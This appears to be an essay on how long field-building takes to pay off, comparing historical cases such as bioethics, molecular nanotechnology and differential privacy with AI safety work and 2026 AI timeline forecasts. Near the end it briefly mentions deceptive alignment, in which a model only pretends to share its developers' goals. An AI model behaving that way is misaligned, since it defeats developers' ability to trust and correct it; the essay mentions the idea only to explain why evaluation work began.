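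The first clear use came later in the decade. Scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US government doctors left Black men with the disease untreated, had created demand for rules on medical research. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission on research with human subjects. Tom Beauchamp, who had joined the Kennedy Institute in 1973 or 1974, was the main author of the commission's Belmont Report, which named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Muehlhauser dates the report to 1978, when the commission completed it, but the more usual date is 1979, when the government published it in the *Federal Register*. The government revised its rules on human research in 1981.

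The Belmont Report came about ten years after the founding of the Hastings Center and about eight years after that of the Kennedy Institute at Georgetown. Counting only milestones at universities would have moved the starting point just two years later. Bioethics had a university base at Georgetown almost from the beginning, so it is a weaker test of how fields develop outside universities than its nonprofit origins suggest.

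Hospitals changed more slowly than research policy. Baker, the historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, describes a 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds. Only 4.3 percent had an ethics committee, a group that helps staff and families with difficult decisions. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting up these committees, and by 1985 about 60 percent of hospitals had one. The rise is so steep that the two figures may come from different kinds of hospitals, but committees clearly became more common. In 1988 the body that accredits American hospitals began to require a committee or something equivalent.

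In this case, the institutes were a better early sign of influence than required ethics courses in medical schools. Those courses became standard only at some point between 1972 and 1984, so anyone who waited for them would probably have missed the Belmont Report.

Muehlhauser estimates that the funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He suspects the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but says this is hard to know.

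### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things with tiny machines, called assemblers, that would bond atoms together with great precision. Eric Drexler presented the idea to the public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and co-founded a nonprofit, the Foresight Institute, the same year. The institute held its first research conference in 1989, and Drexler published a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992.

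In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates US government spending on research at very small scales. According to Muehlhauser, the initiative largely left Drexler out and put his ideas aside in favour of more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. That work now makes up most of what people call nanotechnology, while assemblers have attracted little funding or scientific attention. Someone who followed only the word "nanotechnology" would have mistaken the initiative for a success for Drexler's field.

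Molecular nanotechnology's conference and technical book were empty milestones, because they led to little work on assemblers. The conference should have been a warning, because Foresight organized it itself and it didn't show that any university had committed money to the subject. Counting every later journal and degree course with "nanotechnology" in its name would have been a worse mistake, since most of them belong to the chemistry and materials research that displaced Drexler's program. Drexler's popular writing may have helped make the word attractive to politicians, in which case he influenced policy, but not in the way he intended.

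Muehlhauser suggests three reasons why the field grew so slowly. Its advocates sought a wide audience before doing much technical work, which annoyed chemists who thought an unproven idea was getting more attention than their own research. The advocates also dismissed mainstream chemistry, the field most likely to supply them with researchers and money. Chemists then worked to keep them out.

He saw the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. His detailed examples of exclusion, such as professional societies blocking new members, are about cryonics and come from an account by one of its supporters. The evidence that chemists excluded Drexler's field is thinner.

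Muehlhauser also acknowledges a much simpler explanation, which is that assemblers may not be feasible. In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published a debate between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who thought that such machines couldn't work. If Smalley was right, being less hostile would have won the field more supporters but wouldn't have produced a working technology. Comparing the field with bioethics can't settle how much the hostility mattered, because ethicists didn't have to build anything before a government could use their advice.

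### How far Muehlhauser's finding goes

The nanotechnology case qualifies Muehlhauser's main conclusion that the obvious ways of building a field often work. Foresight tried some of these methods, and philanthropists kept the field going for decades, but it stayed small. Muehlhauser also didn't count how many fields had tried each method and failed, so "often" isn't a measured success rate.

Muehlhauser's evidence beyond bioethics includes geriatrics, the branch of medicine that treats older people. American geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and professional societies by the early 1980s, but it was small for a country whose large postwar generation would grow old. The John A. Hartford Foundation then paid for training, research centers, fellowships and new courses. By 2012 it had made 560 grants in geriatrics worth $451 million. Muehlhauser says many of these efforts worked quite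 well and some disappointed. He has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them, though he finds it hard to judge whether the money was well spent.

His caveats apply more strongly to nanotechnology than to bioethics. He looked at bioethics fairly thoroughly, but he calls his other case studies quicker and more impressionistic, and warns that they are even more likely to be mistaken. He mostly didn't cite particular sources for them. His account of nanotechnology also drew on conversations with early advocates for which he had no publishable notes. He gets at least one date wrong when he writes that President George W. Bush created the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003. The initiative had existed since the Clinton administration, and Bush signed a law in 2003 that gave it a statutory basis. A lag calculated from the 2003 date would be about three years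 too long.

### The dates side by side

| Field | Founding work | First academic milestone | First clear use | Error from relying on milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical quality control | 1924: Shewhart's memorandum | 1931: Shewhart's book (the professional society came in 1946) | 1933: first outside standard, after undated use at Western Electric | Missed influence if one waits for the society, but little error with the book |
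| Information theory | 1948: Shannon's paper | 1951–1953: professional group, university teaching and journal | 1960s: commercial decoders, then a space mission in 1968 | Empty milestone for about a decade, followed by very wide use |
| Bioethics | 1969: Hastings Center | 1971: Kennedy Institute at Georgetown | 1978–1979: Belmont Report | Little or none, unless one waits for required medical school courses |
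| Molecular nanotechnology | 1986: Drexler's book and the Foresight Institute | 1989: first Foresight conference | None for assemblers, though the government adopted the word in 2000 | Empty milestone |

These four cases show what can happen but not how often. They were chosen because their outcomes are known and their histories have been written, and two of them come from the same telephone company. Even four fields picked at random would be too few to give a useful estimate. If milestones had worked well for one of the four, the share of all fields where milestones work well could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent.

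## How the choice of comparison changes the expected payoff date

Suppose a funder starts a field-building project in November 2026 and wants to know when it will change what AI developers or governments do. The answer could be 2028, 2031 or 2040, depending on which past case the funder compares it with. The funder also needs a deadline, after which AI is so capable that influence on its development comes too late to matter much. The choice between a 5-year lag (2031) and a 14-year lag (2040) changes the decision only if the deadline falls between late 2031 and late 2040. In October 2025 a well-known forecast gave a date in that period, but a year later the date had moved to 2030, before the project would have influence under either lag.

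The lags are also less certain than they look. The lag for RLHF was 5 years by one reasonable count and 14 by another. For differential privacy, the slow case here, it was from 2 to 15 years, depending on the count.

### Where the three lags come from

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in a 2006 paper. A procedure $M$ that turns a database into a published result is differentially private if

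$$P(M(A) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(B) \in S)$$

for any two databases $A$ and $B$ that differ by one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible results. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing your record can make a result at most about 10.5 percent more likely, so nobody can learn much about you from it. To publish a headcount this way, a statistician can add random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$, which here is 10 people. That hardly matters for a city but could ruin the figure for a short street.

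"Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis" introduced differential privacy in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used the method 14 years later, in the 2020 census. Its adoption fits the usual picture of academic influence, in which theorists publish an idea and a government adopts it after many more papers.

Two cases from AI safety were much faster than differential privacy. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published their RLHF paper in 2017, and OpenAI was using the method in its products by 2022. ARC Evals proposed responsible scaling policies in September 2023, and California's SB 53 followed two years later. For a project that starts now, the 5-year lag gives a payoff date of late 2031 and the 2-year lag gives late 2028, compared with late 2040 for the lag from differential privacy.

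### What the forecasts predict

The earliest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes AI predictions. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, brought forward his median, the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August he had moved it to November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

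In November the group turned to a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. A company would prefer such AI researchers, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development. Their most important new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent in even their most aggressive forecast.

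Outsiders can't check much of this evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent.

The middle forecast comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In late October 2026, about 1,900 forecasters had answered the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). Their median forecast was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. A year earlier, the median had been June 2033.

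The latest date comes from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that their median for AGI was 2050. They were forecasting AI that outperforms the top 10 percent of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel thought 80 percent likely. The implied chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about $0.8 \times 0.5$, or 40 percent, and the median without that condition would be later than 2050.

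A forecast of 2050 may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This comparison can't show how far off a forecast of 2050 is, because errors over 24 years may be much larger or smaller than errors over 18 months.

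### Which projects would finish in time

| Forecast | Event | Median date | 2-year lag (late 2028) | 5-year lag (late 2031) | 14-year lag (late 2040) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | First general AI system | June 2033 | In time | In time | Too late |
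| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | In time | In time | In time |

The choice between 5 and 14 years changes the funding decision only under the older Metaculus forecast. A funder who believes Kokotajlo should reject both projects, and one who believes the Forecasting Research Institute's experts can accept both. Under the current Metaculus median, the choice that matters is between 2 and 5 years. The 5-year project would pay off only one year too late, which is a weak reason to reject it when the Metaculus range spans more than eight years.

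The forecasts are for different events, and a funder doesn't have to use any of them as a deadline. If the project would train software engineers for safety work, an automated coder might make much of it pointless. A law on testing models before release might still be useful then, since people would still be releasing models. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it could be too late a deadline, because AI may take over AI research well before it outperforms professionals in most other work. A funder can't get a deadline from another forecast, "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026*, because, as Lee points out, the report doesn't define AGI.

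Some projects might also move the deadline. AI Futures Project assumed in its August forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments intervening to slow it down. A policy group that persuaded governments to slow development would give every other project more time, so judging the group against a fixed date would undervalue it.

### Allowing for failure

So far the comparison has treated every project as certain to work. A better estimate is

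$$\text{expected payoff} = s \times P(D > L)$$

where $s$ is the chance that the project ever succeeds, $L$ is its lag, and $D$ is the number of years until the deadline. It counts a success before the deadline as worth 1 and anything later as worth nothing.

Suppose the deadline has a 25 percent chance of falling in each of four periods: the first 3 years, years 3 to 8, years 8 to 20, and after year 20. Within each of the first three periods, every year is equally likely. These numbers are close to the Metaculus forecast of October 2025, measured from that month, if its range covered the middle half of the predictions, as Metaculus ranges normally do.

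A project with a 5-year lag finishes in time if the deadline falls in years 5 to 8 or at any point after that. The chance is

$$0.25 \times \tfrac{3}{5} + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.65$$

For a 14-year lag, it is

$$0.25 \times \tfrac{6}{12} + 0.25 = 0.375$$

Since $0.375 / 0.65$ is about 0.58, the faster project is the better bet if its chance of success is more than about 58 percent of the slower one's. For example, if the slower project has a 50 percent chance of working, the faster one needs more than about a 29 percent chance.

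This threshold depends on the forecast. Treating Metaculus's October 2026 range the same way gives the 5-year project about a 46 percent chance of finishing in time and the 14-year project less than 25 percent, so the threshold is at most 55 percent and probably well below that. A funder who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's experts should set it at 60 percent or more, because they give at least a 60 percent chance that AGI comes after 2040. Kokotajlo's August forecast gives less than a 10 percent chance that an automated coder arrives after April 2030. If the coder's arrival is the deadline, both projects lose over nine tenths of their value, and the funder would do better to look for a project quicker than either.

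The threshold also assumes that the two successes would be equally valuable. If the slower project's success would be twice as valuable, the threshold rises from 58 percent to about 115 percent, so the faster project would need a better chance of success than the slower one.

Counting years of use favours the faster project. If both projects succeed, developers could use the faster one's results for nine years before the slower one produced any. Suppose value grows with every year of use before the deadline, and only the first 20 years count. In the illustration, a success after 5 years then gets an average of 6.2 years of use, and a success after 14 years gets 1.9. The faster project would need only about 30 percent of the slower one's chance of success to match its expected value.

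### Changing the start and end dates

All these calculations assume lags of 5 and 14 years. Each lag depends on which two dates are compared, and other choices of dates are at least as reasonable.

| Case | Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 2006 paper | 2008: a Census Bureau map of where people live and work | 2 |
| Differential privacy | 2006 paper | 2014: Google's Chrome browser | 8 |
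| Differential privacy | 2006 paper | 2020 census | 14 |
| RLHF | 2017 paper | 2022: OpenAI's products | 5 |
| RLHF | 2008 or 2009: TAMER papers | 2022: OpenAI's products | 13 or 14 |
| Scaling policies | 2023 proposal | 2023: Anthropic's first policy | 0 |
| Scaling policies | 2023 proposal | 2025: SB 53 | 2 |

Differential privacy began partly in industry. Dwork and McSherry worked at Microsoft when they wrote the 2006 paper, while Nissim and Smith were at academic institutions in Israel. Two years later, the Census Bureau used a variant of the method in OnTheMap, an online tool that shows commuting patterns. Google used differential privacy to collect statistics from Chrome users in 2014, and Apple announced in 2016 that it would use it on iPhones. The census was a much larger test, but the idea had already changed what organizations did. The census date is also debatable, because the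 bureau didn't publish the detailed results it had protected this way until August 2021, which would make the lag 15 years.

The milestones would have been a fair guide to when the companies used the method, though not to when the bureau first used it. Dwork and Aaron Roth published the standard textbook in 2014, the year Google began using differential privacy in Chrome and six years before the 2020 census.

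If we count from TAMER, its forerunner from 2008 and 2009, RLHF took 13 or 14 years to reach OpenAI's products, about as long as differential privacy took to reach the census. In the illustration, a project with a 13-year lag has a 40 percent chance of finishing in time, only slightly better than the 37.5 percent for a 14-year lag.

The original comparison also mixes different kinds of influence, because it measures RLHF up to a company's product and differential privacy up to a national census. If both are measured up to a widely used company product, the lags are 5 years for RLHF and 8 for differential privacy. The 8-year project has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time, so the 5-year project would need about 77 percent of the slower one's chance of success to match it, instead of 58 percent. For influence on governments, the lag is 2 years for SB 53 and either 2 or 14 for differential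 privacy, depending on whether the commuting map counts.

A funder can sensibly measure the wait from the stage of work it would pay for. Someone who pays engineers to turn a published method into a product should count from something like the 2017 paper. Someone who pays for basic research should count from something like TAMER, and should expect that most such research won't lead to anything like ChatGPT. The end date should match the change the funder wants. A funder who wanted to change one company's rules would have seen a result within a week of the ARC Evals proposal, when Anthropic's first policy came out, while a funder who wanted a law would have waited two years.

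### The cases that never paid off

RLHF and scaling policies are on the list because they succeeded. MIRI began new research directions in the same year as the RLHF paper but later abandoned them, so those directions have no lag to include in an average.

Suppose researchers start ten projects in the same year. One changes a product after 5 years, and the other nine never do. The average lag among successes is 5 years, but a new project has only a 10 percent chance of success. If a success after 5 years is worth 0.65, as in the illustration, the new project's expected payoff is $0.1 \times 0.65$, or 0.065. A funder who used the 5-year lag but ignored the nine failures would expect ten times as much.

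Recent cases are also biased toward short lags. Three years after ARC Evals made its proposal, no idea from 2023 could have had an observed lag longer than three years. Some other safety proposals from that year may become law in 2035, but today they look like failures or are missing from the comparison. Ideas from 2006 have had two decades to produce long lags, so the lags measured for recent ideas would look shorter even if influence had always taken equally long. Avoiding this bias would require listing all the proposals from a given year, including those that have had no effect yet, and measuring what share had an effect within two years, within five and so on.

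The slow case is also a success. Many ideas with academic backing, such as molecular nanotechnology, never reach a census or anything like it. Leaving out the failures makes both kinds of project look more successful than they are, and it isn't clear which benefits more. Comparing them properly requires the ratio of their success rates, and nobody appears to have measured either rate.

### From one idea to an institution

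RLHF, scaling policies and differential privacy are ideas, but field-building usually pays for people and organizations that have yet to come up with the ideas that will matter. A funder who pays for a PhD has to wait for the student to learn to do research and then for somebody to use the result. An American computing doctorate typically takes 5.7 years, and adding RLHF's lag of 5 years makes the wait 10.7 years, which lowers the chance of finishing in time from 65 to 44 percent in the illustration. With a fellowship that lasts 15 months including its extension, the wait is just over 6 years and the chance is 59 percent. Both totals are rough, because students can do influential work before they finish and some fellows already have most of a doctorate.

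But an institution can have many payoffs. People at the Kennedy Institute wrote a textbook and helped write the Belmont Report, and they could go on teaching afterwards. The date of the first payoff is therefore a poor measure of an institution's value, especially if the deadline is far away. A single idea, such as a scaling policy, may arrive sooner but have no further effect unless somebody maintains it.

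The career of Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, shows how hard it is to date the return on this kind of spending. In 2015, during his first week at university, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the risks of advanced AI. He went on to a master's and a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and joined MATS in early 2023. Later that year he founded Apollo, an evaluation organization, after concluding that nobody was testing models for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. That was eight years after he was given the book, about a year after the grant, and only months after he joined MATS. All three probably helped, so a funder of MATS who claimed the whole result after a few months would also be taking credit for the earlier years.

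### Evidence and arguments from field-builders

Hobbhahn's story is one of several that a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving collected to argue for more field-building. She chose people whose work she considered important, so the stories show how success can happen but not how often. In the organization's broader 2023 survey, the most common answers after student groups were 80,000 Hours, with 20 percent of respondents, and effective altruism conferences, with 12 percent. Nine of the 329 respondents named FHI, and six named MATS. MATS was still very new, so the main reason so few named it may be that its alumni had had little time to find jobs.

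The respondents named these influences without prompting, which makes their answers more convincing than if they had ticked boxes next to the names of the funder's grantees. But Coefficient Giving has an interest in the answers, because it ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The survey also can't be used to estimate $s$, the success rate in the formula, because it left out students who went to the same meetings but chose other careers. To estimate $s$, the funder would have to follow everyone who attended, and preferably some similar students who didn't.

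Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the grantmaker he felt that the field was somewhat better off each year because of capacity-building done in that year or the one before. If he is right, some field-building has benefits within two years, before the current Metaculus median date. But this was only an impression, and it was about the state of the safety field, which can improve well before any developer or government changes what it does.

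Published advice on short timelines is mostly about which projects to choose, not how long they take. Forethought argues that some slow investments are worth more if very capable AI is far off, which is consistent with the formula. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail with no fallback if AI took longer. No single project in the table above easily passes both tests. In the illustration, a funder who pays only for 14-year projects gets nothing in the 62.5 percent of cases where the deadline comes first. A funder who pays only for 2-year projects gets results in time in 83 percent of cases, but may have nobody left to do the work if the deadline is 20 years away.
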